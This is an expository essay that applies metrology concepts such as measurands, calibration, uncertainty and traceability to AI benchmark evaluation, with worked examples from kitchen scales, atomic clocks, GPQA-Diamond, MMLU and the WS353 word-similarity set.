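# Metrology, calibration and traceability as models for AI evaluation

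## Basic ideas of measurement science and AI testing

Metrology is the science of measurement and its application. It covers how to define a unit such as the kilogram, how to put that definition into a form that workshops can use, and how to estimate the uncertainty of a measurement. Metrology makes it possible for a bolt from a Korean factory to fit a nut from a German one, even if the two factories have never compared their measuring tools. In AI evaluation, a far younger practice, developers, governments and independent researchers set tasks for AI models, grade the output and publish a score, often the percentage of tasks that a model got right. Readers then compare scores between models, between laboratories and from one year to the next, much as they would compare lengths or masses. It is an open question whether the methods that made lengths and masses comparable can do the same for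 AI scores.

Nearly all of those metrology terms come from the *International vocabulary of metrology*, which metrologists call the VIM. It is produced by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which has eight international organisations as members. The definitions used here are from the third edition, published in 2012. In January 2026, JCGM decided to send the final draft of a fourth edition to its member organisations for a six-month vote, according to the minutes of its *28th Meeting* (2026).

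### From a kitchen scale to the kilogram

Suppose a cook puts an empty bowl on a digital kitchen scale, presses the zero button and tips in some flour. The display shows 506 g. (The numbers in this example are invented, but ordinary.)

When a cook weighs flour to find its mass, that mass is the measurand. JCGM's entry *2.3 measurand* defines the term as the "quantity intended to be measured". An older edition had "particular quantity subject to measurement". The change to "intended" matters because the quantity an instrument measures can differ from the one somebody wants to know. In JCGM's example, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, but the rod is in a room at 23 °C, where a metre of steel is roughly 35 micrometres longer. Somebody has to correct for the difference, which is possible only if the measurand's definition specifies the temperature. Flour has a smaller version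 of this problem because it absorbs water from damp air, so its dry mass and its mass as it sits in the bowl are different measurands.

The 506 on the display is an indication, the value that an instrument provides. JCGM's *4.1 indication* adds that this value need not be of the same kind of quantity as the one being measured. Most kitchen scales detect force through a small metal bar that bends under the load, and convert the force to grams with a factor stored at the factory. Gravity is about half a per cent stronger at the poles than at the equator, so a scale set up at the equator would show two or three grams too many for half a kilogram of flour at the pole, although the flour's mass is the same. Gravity is an influence quantity here. Under the VIM definition that NPL India, the Indian metrology institute, has put online, an influence quantity does not affect the measured quantity but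 affects the relation between the indication and the result.

To find out what mass a reading of 506 corresponds to, the cook borrows a brass weight whose certificate gives its mass as 500 g, with a stated uncertainty. The weight is a measurement standard. JCGM's *5.1 measurement standard* requires that a standard realise the definition of a quantity, have a stated value with an uncertainty, and be used as a reference. In English, "standard" can also mean a written document of the kind that ISO, the international standards organisation, publishes, and in AI policy it almost always has this second meaning. French has separate words, *étalon* for the weight and *norme* for the document.

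The scale shows 503 g with the 500 g brass weight on it, so it reads 3 g high near 500 g. This comparison is the first half of a calibration. As JCGM defines it, calibration first establishes how an instrument's indications relate to the values that measurement standards supply, and then uses that relation to get a measurement result from an indication. The cook does the second half by subtracting 3 g from the scale's reading for the flour, which gives 503 g. None of this changes the scale. Pressing a reset button until the display shows 500 would be an adjustment, a separate operation after which a careful cook would calibrate again.

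The 3 g is an error, which JCGM's *2.16 measurement error* defines as a measured value minus a reference value. The cook can know this error for the brass weight because it has a reference value. The flour has none, so the cook can't know its remaining error and can only estimate how large it might plausibly be. This estimate is the uncertainty, a number that describes the spread of values one could attribute to the measurand given the available information. Under JCGM's *2.26 measurement uncertainty*, it can be expressed as a standard deviation, called the standard uncertainty, or as a multiple of one. If the cook's standard uncertainty is 1 g, doubling it gives an expanded uncertainty of 2 g and a result of 503 g ± 2 g, an interval that should cover the true mass about 95% of the time. Laboratories list the sources of uncertainty and their sizes in a table called an uncertainty budget.

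Metrologists disagree about how to define uncertainty. For the new VIM, some proposed defining it as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". This is nearly the wording in the quality manual of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Of the roughly 450 people who gave an opinion at a webinar in July 2025, two thirds were in favour, and half wanted more justification before deciding. JCGM kept the old mathematical definition in the draft.

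If the cook weighs the same flour four times in two minutes and sees 505, 506, 506 and 507, the small scatter reflects the scale's repeatability. JCGM's entry 2.20, *repeatability condition of measurement*, specifies the same procedure, operator, instrument, conditions and place, over a short time. Reproducibility is agreement when these conditions change; JCGM lists different locations, operators and measuring systems. If three neighbours weigh the flour on their own scales and get 498, 503 and 511, reproducibility is much worse than repeatability. The cook's own four readings revealed neither this wider spread nor the 3 g error.

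That leaves the question of why anyone should believe the brass weight. A calibration laboratory gave it a value by comparing it with a better weight. A national institute had done the same for the laboratory's weight, and the institute's own kilogram goes back to the definition of the unit. JCGM's example of a good 1 kg standard has a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms. The laboratory's weight might be good to a milligram and the cook's to 25 milligrams, while the scale is good to about a gram. Each step down inherits the doubt from the step above and adds its own. (The last step swamps the rest here, so a better brass weight would do nothing for the cook.)

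A result with such a history has metrological traceability, which means that it can be related to a reference through what JCGM's *2.41 metrological traceability* calls a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which contributes to the uncertainty. People often use the word loosely, but *Metrological Traceability*, in which Possolo, Bruce and Watters answer questions from NIST's customers, applies it only to measurement results, not to scales or laboratories. Owning an instrument that NIST calibrated does not make its readings traceable. Traceability also puts no limit on the uncertainty. A flour result of 503 g ± 200 g could be traceable and still be too uncertain to bake with.

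### The world measurement system

The cook's chain used to start from a metal cylinder near Paris that was by definition one kilogram. Metrologists used it only about once every 50 years, which, as Possolo and colleagues point out, made it hard to keep working standards in line with it. A redefinition of the International System of Units (SI) replaced the cylinder with a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of nature. Any laboratory with a Kibble balance, an instrument that weighs an object against an electromagnetic force, can now realise the kilogram for itself.

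The institutions around the traceability chain go back to the Metre Convention of 1875. This treaty set up the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, from its French name), which coordinates the system. National metrology institutes, such as NIST in the United States, PTB in Germany and KRISS in Korea, form the next level. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a position paper from NPL, the British institute, says that these institutes maintain a country's measurement standards and provide traceability to the SI at stated levels of uncertainty. It also argues that they should bring the same skills to AI. The institutes compare their standards with one another and accept one another's calibration certificates under a mutual recognition arrangement.

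Most users, such as factories, hospitals and kitchens, are at the end of the traceability chain and never deal with a national institute. They send their weights and thermometers to a commercial calibration laboratory, and a separate accreditation body checks that the laboratory is competent for that task. A good part of the motive for this system is trade. In a 2018 joint declaration on traceability, BIPM and its partners argue that demonstrably equivalent measurements remove a technical barrier to trade, since an importer who can rely on the exporter's certificate doesn't need to repeat the test.

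### An AI evaluation, from question set to score

Suppose a laboratory wants to publish how well a language model answers university chemistry questions. It writes 500 test items, each a question with a reference answer. It also writes a prompt, the text that goes around each question and tells the model how to answer, for example by showing its working and putting the final answer on the last line.

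The model usually runs on the computers of the model provider, the company that sells access to it, so the laboratory sends its questions over the internet and sees only the responses. The laboratory also has to choose sampling settings. A language model produces text piece by piece, computing probabilities for the next piece and then drawing one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and other settings limit how long the model may run on each answer. Because the draw is random, the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

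A program called the harness runs the test. It inserts each question into the prompt, sends the prompt to the model, tries again if the connection fails, finds the final answer in the reply and has it graded. Some tests let the model act as an agent, searching the web or running code over many steps. These tests also need a scaffold, which is software that gives the model its tools, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. The harness can grade a numerical answer by comparing it with the reference answer. For a written explanation, it often uses a judge model, a second language model that receives the question, the reference answer and grading instructions, and marks the explanation right or wrong. In this run the harness counts 412 right answers out of 500, and the laboratory publishes a score of 82.4%.

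In the kitchen example, the flour was the object, the scale was the instrument and 506 g was the reading. In the AI test, the model is the object, 82.4% is the reading, and the instrument consists of the items, the prompt, the harness and the judge model. Suppose a chemist reviews the failures and finds nine correct answers that the harness rejected because the model wrote 5 kJ where the answer key had 5000 J. The pass rate should have been 421 out of 500, or 84.2%. The missing 1.8 points are an error of the instrument, since the model and its answers are the same.

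The scaffold is harder to classify as instrument or object. For a researcher studying the bare model, it is part of the instrument, and a poor one will lower the score. For a company buying a finished coding agent, it is part of the object, because the company gets the scaffold along with the model. Both are reasonable things to measure, but they are different measurands. Sampling settings are also hard to classify. They can be conditions that belong in the definition of the measurand, like the rod's 20 °C, or merely something the laboratory happened to choose. The model provider has no real counterpart in the kitchen example. It keeps control of the object throughout, and it can update the model or its hidden instructions without changing the name.

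The 412 is a count, and traceability is awkward to apply to counts. Possolo and colleagues discuss a technician who finds 63 neutrophils among 100 white blood cells and might report 63 give or take 8. They argue that tracing the 63 to the number one is trivial, and that the important standard is the one for identifying a neutrophil, which the SI does not contain. The chemistry test similarly needs a standard for deciding which answers are correct, and the laboratory has only its own answer key and grading rules.

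Whether AI testing counts as measurement depends on the definition. NIST defines measurement broadly enough to include computational processes and the properties of virtual objects. The VIM is stricter. Its entry *2.1 measurement*, published by JCGM, includes counting but presupposes a calibrated measuring system. If nobody has calibrated the harness, the items and the judge model against anything, the 82.4% score is better described as an indication, like the 506 g reading before the check with the brass weight.

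### Two senses of "calibration"

Machine-learning researchers use "calibration" differently, to mean how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right on 90% of the questions where it puts its chance of being right at 90%. A model that is right on only 70% of those questions is overconfident.

Calibration in the machine-learning sense is a property of the model, the object under test. In metrology, it is an operation performed on the measuring instrument. Neither implies the other. A model's confidence can match its true accuracy perfectly while the test harness marks one correct answer in fifty as wrong, and a carefully calibrated test can show that a model is wildly overconfident. "Confidence calibration" is a safer name for the machine-learning sense, with "calibration" alone reserved for the metrological one.

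### NIST's open questions

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests leading AI models and works with the companies that make them. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a CAISI blog post by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists questions the field has yet to answer.

Many of them concern validity, meaning whether a test measures what people take it to measure. A benchmark (a fixed, published test) may record accuracy on a set of maths problems but be reported as a measure of "mathematical reasoning". It is also unclear how far results carry over from the test to real use, how much they depend on the choice of prompt, how to detect that a model's training data included the test items, and when an evaluator can rely on a judge model. Other questions concern how to interpret the results. Some reports leave out error bars, many have no human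 baseline, and there is no settled method for ranking models or reconciling benchmarks that disagree. The remaining questions, about measurement outside test conditions, are whether AI help makes people better at physical tasks such as biological laboratory work, what effect safeguards have once a product is in use, and how to involve users and subject experts in the assessment.

Keller and colleagues' list, which they call a selection, has an entry on uncertainty and one on comparing models, but none on reference standards or chains of calibration, which connected the cook's flour to the kilogram. They write that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". People still compare the scores across laboratories and years, without the shared references, documented calibration chains and regular cross-checks that make it safe to compare two masses.

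## How a reading becomes a measurement

The cook's scale showed 506 g, and the cook concluded that the flour had a mass of 503 g, give or take 2 g. To get from the digits on the display to a conclusion about the flour, the cook assumed that the scale's error is the same for flour as for brass, that the error had not drifted since the check, and that the zero button had cancelled the bowl's weight. Since the early 2000s, a group of philosophers and metrologists has argued that assumptions like these are what turn a reading into a measurement, in physics as much as anywhere else. This view is called the model-based account.

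### Readings and results

Eran Tal, a philosopher at McGill University and one of the account's main proponents, sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Measurement in Science*. On this account, a measurement has two levels. The first is a physical process, in which an object, an instrument and their surroundings interact and leave the instrument in some final state. The second is a model of that process, a simplified description of how the quantity of interest and various disturbances together produce the final state. The indication is part of the physical process. The result is a claim about the object that people can infer only with the model, so two people with the same indications and different models can reach different results.

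A good example comes from astronomy, where Mari, Carbone and colleagues (2017), in *A structural interpretation of measurement and some related epistemological issues*, work through the weighing of a pair of stars that orbit each other. Newton's law of gravitation connects the pair's total mass $M$ to the distance $r$ between the stars and the time $T$ that they take to complete an orbit:

$$M = \frac{4\pi^2 r^3}{G\,T^2}$$

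where $G$ is the gravitational constant. If $r$ is in Earth–Sun distances and $T$ in years, this simplifies to $M = r^3/T^2$, in units of the Sun's mass.

At the telescope, an astronomer reads only angles and dates. Suppose two stars appear 2 arcseconds apart, take 40 years to orbit each other, and are 10 parsecs (about 33 light years) away. Two arcseconds at that distance correspond to 20 Earth–Sun distances, so by Kepler's third law the total mass is $20^3/40^2$, or 5 Suns. But this assumes that we see the orbit face-on. If the orbit is tilted by 60° so that the separation looks half its real size, the real separation is 40 Earth–Sun distances and the mass is 40 Suns, although the readings are the same. Astronomers use more of the orbital model to find the tilt. A tilted orbit looks like an ellipse with the centre of mass away from its focus, by an amount that depends on the tilt.

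Mari and colleagues use such cases against simpler views of measurement. One of these, operationalism, holds that the quantity measured is whatever the instrument interacts with. But a telescope interacts with light, and the result is about mass. Another, the representational theory, holds that measuring means assigning numbers to things so that relations among the numbers mirror relations among the things. In *Outline of a general model of measurement*, Frigerio, Giordani and Mari (2010) object that almost anything passes this test, because mathematically any collection of objects can be represented this way if there are enough real numbers. They also want a result to carry information about the object and not about its surroundings (objectivity), and they want different people to be able to interpret it in the same way (intersubjectivity).

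Whether an AI benchmark counts as a measurement depends on how strictly measurement is defined. Herbert Dingle's 1950 definition, "any precisely specified operation that yields a number", would include every AI benchmark. Some theorists accept only quantities with meaningful ratios, which would exclude most of psychology. In *Measurement Across the Sciences* (2023), Mari, a metrologist, and Wilson and Maul, who work in psychometrics (the measurement of psychological attributes), look for a position in between. They judge a measurement by whether it is objective and intersubjective enough for its purpose, so the same test score might be good enough for one decision but not for another.

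### The standard second

The SI defines the second as the duration of exactly 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in a caesium-133 atom. The atom must be unperturbed, with no magnetic field, gravity, heat radiation or other atoms nearby. No laboratory has such an atom. Laboratories do have over a dozen caesium clocks that come close, as Tal (2023) explains in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*. The clocks' raw rates differ slightly because conditions differ between laboratories, so metrologists would contradict themselves if they treated every clock as exactly right.

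Instead, physicists model each clock in detail and estimate how far its rate is from that of the ideal atom. Collisions between atoms are one source of deviation. A laboratory can't eliminate them, but it can change the density of the atoms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a clock runs slow against a steady reference by 3.0 parts in $10^{15}$ at its usual density and by 2.2 parts at half that density. If physicists expect from theory that the shift is proportional to density, they can calculate that the clock would be slow by $2 \times 2.2 - 3.0 = 1.4$ parts without collisions. Collisions account for the other 1.6 parts, which the laboratory corrects for. If each comparison has a standard uncertainty of 0.1, the extrapolated value has a standard uncertainty of about 0.22, because the calculation doubles one of the errors. That uncertainty goes into the clock's total.

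The corrected rate is that of an ideal clock, which nobody has built. According to PTB's *Realisation of the SI second*, primary clocks differ from other atomic clocks because physicists have extremely good knowledge of the factors that set their rate, and can therefore estimate the uncertainty "on a sound basis". A steadier clock would not qualify as primary if its rate were unexplained.

In the PhilPeople abstract of *How Accurate Is the Standard Second?* (2011), Tal argues that a measurement standard is not perfectly accurate by definition. The written definition does not by itself settle what "second" refers to. Idealised models connect the definition to the many real clocks, and metrologists judge the clocks by comparing them with one another using those models.

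Until 1967, the definition of the second came from astronomy. When the definition changed, the astronomical second had a relative accuracy of about 1 part in $10^8$, or a third of a second a year (Arias, 2019). The people who ran caesium clocks estimated that their clocks were ten thousand times more accurate. Accuracy therefore can't just mean agreement with the official standard, because then no clock could have been more accurate than the standard, and there would have been no reason to switch.

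### Calibration as a test

The cook found that the scale shows 503 g for a 500 g weight and concluded that it reads 3 g high. The same result would also occur if the scale read 0.6% high. Both explanations give the same correction for a load near 500 g. For a reading of 100 g, however, the corrected mass is 97 g if the scale reads 3 g high and 99.4 g if it reads 0.6% high.

The cook needs a second brass weight to tell whether the scale's error is constant or proportional. With a 100 g weight, the scale should show 103 g if the error is constant and about 101 g if it is proportional. If it shows 96 g, both hypotheses are wrong and the cook needs a better model of the scale. Calibration therefore tests a model of the instrument as well as comparing the instrument with a standard. Tal (2017), in *Calibration*, treats calibration as modelling the measurement process. Mari, in *Models of the Measurement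 Process*, adds that even a careful inference from an instrument's output, its calibration and a model is only "plausible in its results", which is why a result needs a stated uncertainty.

The standard needs a model too. If a laboratory set an ordinary clock to run at exactly the same rate as a primary clock, the ordinary clock would have the same bias. Laboratories avoid this by including the primary clock's estimated bias and uncertainty in the calculation. If the primary clock runs 2 units fast and the ordinary clock runs 5 units fast relative to it, the ordinary clock runs 7 units fast relative to the definition of the second. Laboratories that calibrate against different primary clocks then get consistent times, even though the primary clocks' raw rates differ.

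### Accuracy without a true value

The exact true value of a continuous quantity is unknowable, so we can only compare imperfect measurements with each other, and they may all be off in the same direction. Textbooks often explain accuracy with arrows and a target, where accurate arrows land near the bull's eye and precise ones land near each other, but in a real measurement nobody can see the bull's eye.

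The Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes at least five senses of "accuracy" in scientific practice. One of them doesn't refer to a true value, and defines accuracy as how closely the values one could reasonably attribute to a quantity agree with each other, given the data and what is known about the instruments. A result is less accurate in this sense if the evidence allows anything from 501 g to 505 g than if it allows only 502.9 g to 503.1 g. To evaluate this kind of accuracy, scientists check whether models of different measuring processes lead to compatible results. Agreement between a spring scale and a two-pan balance is better evidence than agreement between two spring scales, because the spring scale and the balance have different sources of error (gravity affects the spring scale's reading but cancels out on the balance).

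A shared bias is still possible, but this makes accuracy an estimate that people can revise when they discover a new disturbance, as they do with the uncertainties of atomic clocks.

### Is this circular?

You can trust a mercury thermometer only if you know that mercury expands evenly with temperature, but you need a thermometer to check that. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination. It arises for any new quantity, because you can't use theory to determine which instrument is right until somebody has chosen an instrument with which to apply the theory.

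Scientists replace their standards when they find better ones, which makes little sense if, as one old view held, an instrument is correct by convention. In a single experiment, they can usually find an independent check, such as comparing a mercury thermometer with a gas thermometer, which doesn't depend on the expansion of mercury. The philosopher Hasok Chang gives a historical account of how temperature as a whole became measurable. People began with a rough ordering of things from cold to hot. Crude instruments made the ordering more precise and corrected it in places, which allowed better theories, which led to better instruments. Chang calls each round an epistemic iteration. The process never had a starting point free of assumptions, but each round made theory and instruments fit together more tightly.

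I find this convincing for temperature, where there were many kinds of thermometer and a theory that made sharp predictions about them.

It helps less in a field that has little theory about the quantity being measured and only one kind of instrument, because nothing then forces the rounds to converge.

### Can corrections manufacture agreement?

If every laboratory may correct its readings with a model, a sceptic can suspect that the laboratories adjust their models until the results match. The sceptic could point to Dalton's law, that elements combine in whole-number proportions, which initially conflicted with some of the best measurements available. The historian Thomas Kuhn pointed out that chemists improved their techniques by assuming the law and correcting the measurements that disagreed with it.

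Part of the reply is that a correction needs support from outside the comparison. The correction for collisions in a caesium clock comes from theory and from an experiment on that one clock, so a physicist can work it out without knowing what any other clock shows. The correction also has a stated uncertainty, so anyone can see when two corrected clocks differ by far more than their uncertainties allow. Kuhn himself thought that increasingly precise measurements eventually expose a bad theory, through anomalies that persist and that a rival theory explains better.

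In the abstract of *Individuating quantities* (2019), Tal argues that when two procedures disagree, either one of them is inaccurate or they measure different quantities, and that no possible evidence can settle which. Scientists have to choose the explanation that fits best with everything else they accept. This is especially hard when two AI tests of "reasoning" rank models differently, because researchers have so little other accepted knowledge to check an explanation against.

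### Is the quantity real?

A model can fit the data well even if the quantity in it does not exist. The psychologist Joel Michell accuses psychometricians of assuming that attributes such as intelligence are quantities without seriously testing that assumption. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the differences in scores. He and Gideon Mellenbergh reply to Michell that statistical models of test answers do test the assumption, though indirectly. A researcher supposes that the attribute is quantitative, derives the pattern of answers that should follow, and checks the data for that pattern.

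The model-based account is neutral here, since its sense of accuracy applies whether or not true values exist. The philosopher Paul Teller goes further and argues that even physical quantities are idealisations. For example, "the velocity of sound in air" presupposes air of uniform composition, temperature and pressure, which does not exist. This brings physics and psychology closer together than Michell would accept, but physicists can say how real air differs from the ideal and calculate the effect. There is no comparable calculation for intelligence, or for the "reasoning" of a language model.

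### Target specification bias

Tal's 2023 paper applies the account to machine learning in medicine. Its main case is from 1995, when Rich Caruana worked with a team on software to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Caruana trained a neural network on patient records to predict who would die. It did well, with an AUC of 0.86 (the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher-risk than a randomly chosen survivor, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But a second algorithm, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

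The doctors could explain the prediction. They knew asthma was dangerous for these patients and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. The records were correct, and the prediction was good for patients who would get that treatment. But if doctors had used it to decide whom to admit, they would have sent asthmatics home, and some could have died.

The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if all patients received the same care. Like the caesium atom with no neighbours, this quantity is defined for conditions that do not occur. Tal uses the term "target specification bias" for the gap between the quantity that decision-makers have in mind and the one that the data represent. This bias would remain even if the data were free of two more familiar problems, recording mistakes and faulty labels, such as a diagnostic test that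 misses a disease. More data from the same hospital would not reveal it, since the doctors there would go on treating asthmatics differently.

A corrected model, one that ranks asthmatics as high-risk, would match the records less well, so its measured accuracy would fall even though it would be more useful to the doctors. Tal concludes that developers should report accuracy relative to the quantity decision-makers care about, with an uncertainty, and admits that machine learning's methods for doing so are "in their infancy". Finding the gap between that quantity and the recorded outcomes takes medical knowledge, and patients, doctors and insurers may disagree about which conditions to hold equal.

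The paper is a conceptual argument from known cases, so it does not estimate how large the bias usually is. It also concerns models that predict outcomes, and Tal notes a limit to the analogy with clocks. A machine-learning model is a model of the data, whereas a physicist's model of a clock describes the measuring process and explains why the clock deviates. The point about labels still applies to tests of language models, where the answer key serves as the labels, so a laboratory can perfect its key and still measure something other than what its readers want to know.

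### A model for a score of 80%

Suppose a language model gets 400 of 500 chemistry questions right according to the harness. The 80% is an indication. University of Reading's *Determining the Measurement Function*, written for satellite data, gives a general equation for getting from such inputs to a measurand $Y$:

$$Y = f(X_1, X_2, \ldots, A) + \Delta$$

The $X$s are input quantities and $A$ is a set of calibration parameters. In the illustration below, $\Delta$ stands for any error in the equation itself, and the numbers are invented.

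Grading comes first. If the harness accepts a share $a$ of the wrong answers and rejects a share $r$ of the right ones, a raw score $p$ corresponds to a share $k$ of answers that really are right:

$$k = \frac{p - a}{1 - a - r}$$

With $a$ at 5% and $r$ at 2%, the raw 80% becomes 80.6%. A laboratory can estimate $a$ and $r$ by asking chemists to regrade a sample of the answers. This regrading is the part of the model most like the cook's check with the brass weight.

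Next, the model may have seen some of the questions during training. If it saw a share $m$ of them and gets all of those right for that reason alone, its success rate on the rest is

$$u = \frac{k - m}{1 - m}$$

This gives 80.6% if $m$ is zero, 78.5% if it is 10% and about 72% if it is 30%. The physicist could lower the density of atoms and extrapolate to zero, but an outside evaluator can't reduce a finished model's exposure to the test and usually can't inspect the training data. Trying more prompts can set a lower bound on $e$, the gain that the best possible prompt and tools would bring, but it can never show that no better prompt exists.

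The last step goes from a success rate to a capability. Psychometricians often use the Rasch model, which relates the probability $P$ of a right answer to the test-taker's ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $b$:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b$$

If all 500 questions are equally hard and $P = u + e$, then with $m$ at 10% and $e$ at zero, the ability $\theta$ is 1.3 units above the difficulty $b$. To give $b$ a value, somebody has to fix a scale by testing other people or models on the same questions. Even then, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions, a good fit between the answers and a Rasch model does not establish what the test measures.

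A laboratory can estimate $a$ and $r$ today, and $b$ on a scale of its own choosing. It has at best partial evidence for $m$ and $e$, and almost none for $\Delta$, because $\Delta$ includes the possibility that no single number $\theta$ describes how a language model does chemistry. Robert Mislevy, who works on educational tests, discusses the human version of this problem in his foreword to the book by Mari and colleagues. He writes that for most test-takers it may be good enough to proceed as if the ability existed and the measurement model held. But some people's answers follow such an unusual pattern that they can't be interpreted within the framework, and Mislevy asks whether the property exists for such a person at all. The same question arises for a language model that solves a hard synthesis problem and then miscounts the atoms in a simple molecule.

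## Defining what an AI test measures

A laboratory can measure the share of right answers a language model gives on a particular chemistry test, whether or not the model has a single ability to do chemistry. Evaluators usually define this kind of quantity in a few words, such as "accuracy on MMLU", a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. In 2023, Meta's model LLaMA 65B had two published MMLU scores, 63.7% and 48.8%, because the evaluators had used different harnesses. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue for recording all AI test results in one shared format. Gaps of up to 20 percentage points between nominally identical tests are not uncommon, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

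### What the definition has to fix

The steel rod's length needed a stated temperature. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the standard guide to measurement uncertainty, specifies the temperature, the pressure and the proportions of four gases when it defines the speed of sound in dry air. An evaluator who reports "accuracy on test X" likewise has to state the exact version of the model, the provider that runs it, the prompt, the sampling settings and any tools. The report also needs the token limit (the maximum number of words or parts of words the model may produce), the number of attempts at each question and the scoring rule.

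These details vary between implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, uses each provider's default temperature and normally runs the test 16 times. The code that tadamcz posted as *Epoch AI GPQA implementation (based on inspect_evals)* shuffles the answer options. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* uses five attempts per question, a temperature of 0.6 and a fixed option order. *GPQA* in Inspect Evals, the UK government's library of tests, defaults to four attempts.

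Some of these differences don't change the measurand. An average over four attempts estimates the same quantity as an average over 16, only less precisely. But an evaluator who counts a question as solved when any one of five attempts succeeds is measuring a different quantity. On a question that a model gets right half the time, the average would be 50% and the best-of-five score about 97%.

Sometimes even the kind of quantity is unclear. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and Batzner and colleagues found that evaluators calculate it per token, per word or per byte. For Llama-2-7B, the same predictions give a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word.

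Readers often can't find out which definition an evaluator used. Batzner and colleagues collected results in 31 reporting formats and found that, on average across formats, 23% of records included the temperature or the token limit. The platform that ran the model was missing from 98% of all rows.

### Definitional uncertainty

No definition of a measured quantity can be complete, since that would need an infinite amount of information. JCGM illustrates this with the thickness of a sheet of material at a given temperature. A technician who measures the sheet near one edge and then in the middle will get slightly different values, and both fit the definition because it doesn't specify where to measure. Narrowing the definition, for example to the thickness at the centre, would remove this difference, but using a better micrometer would not.

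Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty, which JCGM's vocabulary describes as "resulting from the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand". It is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand. For "LLaMA 65B's accuracy on MMLU", it was large enough to include two scores 15 points apart. Repeated runs of either harness would not have brought those scores closer.

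The definition also determines which other uncertainties count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model always gets 130 of the GPQA-Diamond questions right, always gets 24 wrong and has an even chance on the other 44. Its expected score is 76.8%. If the measurand is accuracy on exactly these 198 questions, only the 44 uncertain ones add randomness, and the average of 16 runs has a standard uncertainty of 0.4 percentage points. If the measurand is accuracy on graduate-level science questions of this kind, the 198 are a sample from a larger population, and the standard uncertainty of the same average is 2.5 points, nearly all of it from the choice of questions.

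Evaluators rarely say whether a score describes performance on the test's own questions or on a wider population of questions, but the error bar can show which. Epoch AI reports a score of 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Randomness in the model's answers could produce a standard error of at most 0.9 points, so the error bar must refer to the wider population.

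### Benchmarks as instruments

In *Metrology for AI* (2019), Google researchers Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo proposed treating AI benchmarks as measuring instruments and publishing their characteristics, as the maker of a micrometer does. They tried this on WS353, a set of 353 word pairs from 2002 that tests whether software can judge how similar two words are.

The analysis began with the procedure for WS353. Between 13 and 16 people had rated each word pair from 0 to 10, and their average rating served as the reference value. A system under test rates the same pairs. WS353 came without instructions for turning the system's ratings into a score, but most researchers used a rank correlation, which is the indication in this analysis. It is 1 if the system puts the pairs in the same order as the people did and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

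The instrument was not very precise. The ratings for a pair had an average standard deviation of 1.7 points. For "precedent" and "antecedent", the average rating was about 6, but individual ratings ranged from 0 to 9.5. Welty and colleagues then paid 50 online workers to rate all the pairs again. The new averages had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the old ones, and the typical standard deviation rose to 2.06. Some of the biggest changes involved famous names. The rating for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19, which suggests that a full definition of the reference values needs a date.

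Resolution is the smallest difference an instrument can detect. To find it for WS353, a word-similarity benchmark, researchers showed people two word pairs at a time and asked which pair's words were more similar. The answers agreed with WS353 95% of the time only when the pairs' average ratings were at least 1.8 points apart. Almost half of the gaps between pairs in WS353 are smaller than that.

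They also rescored four published systems. The first three columns of numbers below give each system's rank correlation with the original ratings and with two new sets of ratings. The last column gives a different indication, the correlation between the system's distances between word pairs and the raters' distances.

| System | Original ratings | First re-run | Second re-run | Distance correlation, original ratings |
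|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESA | 0.739 | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.506 |
| TSA | 0.784 | 0.706 | 0.635 | 0.576 |
| CLEAR | 0.810 | 0.715 | 0.642 | 0.742 |
| CLEAR+TSA | 0.841 | 0.748 | 0.670 | 0.651 |

Welty and colleagues correlated each system with each rater separately and found no significant difference between any two systems. Their conclusion that WS353 can't distinguish these systems is too strong.

The test treats each system's score as based on ratings from a separate group of people, but the same people's ratings were used to score all four systems, so a paired test would have been more sensitive. The rank correlations also put the systems in the same order with all three sets of ratings.

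However, comparisons across the sets fail. The weakest system, ESA, scores higher on the original ratings than the strongest, CLEAR+TSA, does on the second re-run. CLEAR also ranks first instead of CLEAR+TSA under the distance correlation, so which system is best depends on the choice of correlation, which WS353 leaves open.

The proposal did not become common practice. Six years later, *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still found that AI evaluation "has little in the way of metrology".

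### How much the missing details matter

Epoch AI has tested several of these details on current models. It ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, this difference is not statistically significant, and Epoch saw a similar spread when it repeated the test with the same code. The effect of the prompt could therefore be zero or a few points. Most developers' own GPQA scores are also close to Epoch's, so loose definitions seem to do limited harm on such a simple test. Some published scores differ more. In 2024, the published score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 65%, while Epoch measured 55%.

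The scoring rule can matter more for weak models. Epoch gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, and Yi-34B-Chat scored 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. That score is correct if the measurand includes following the format, but it is a poor measure of how much science the model knows.

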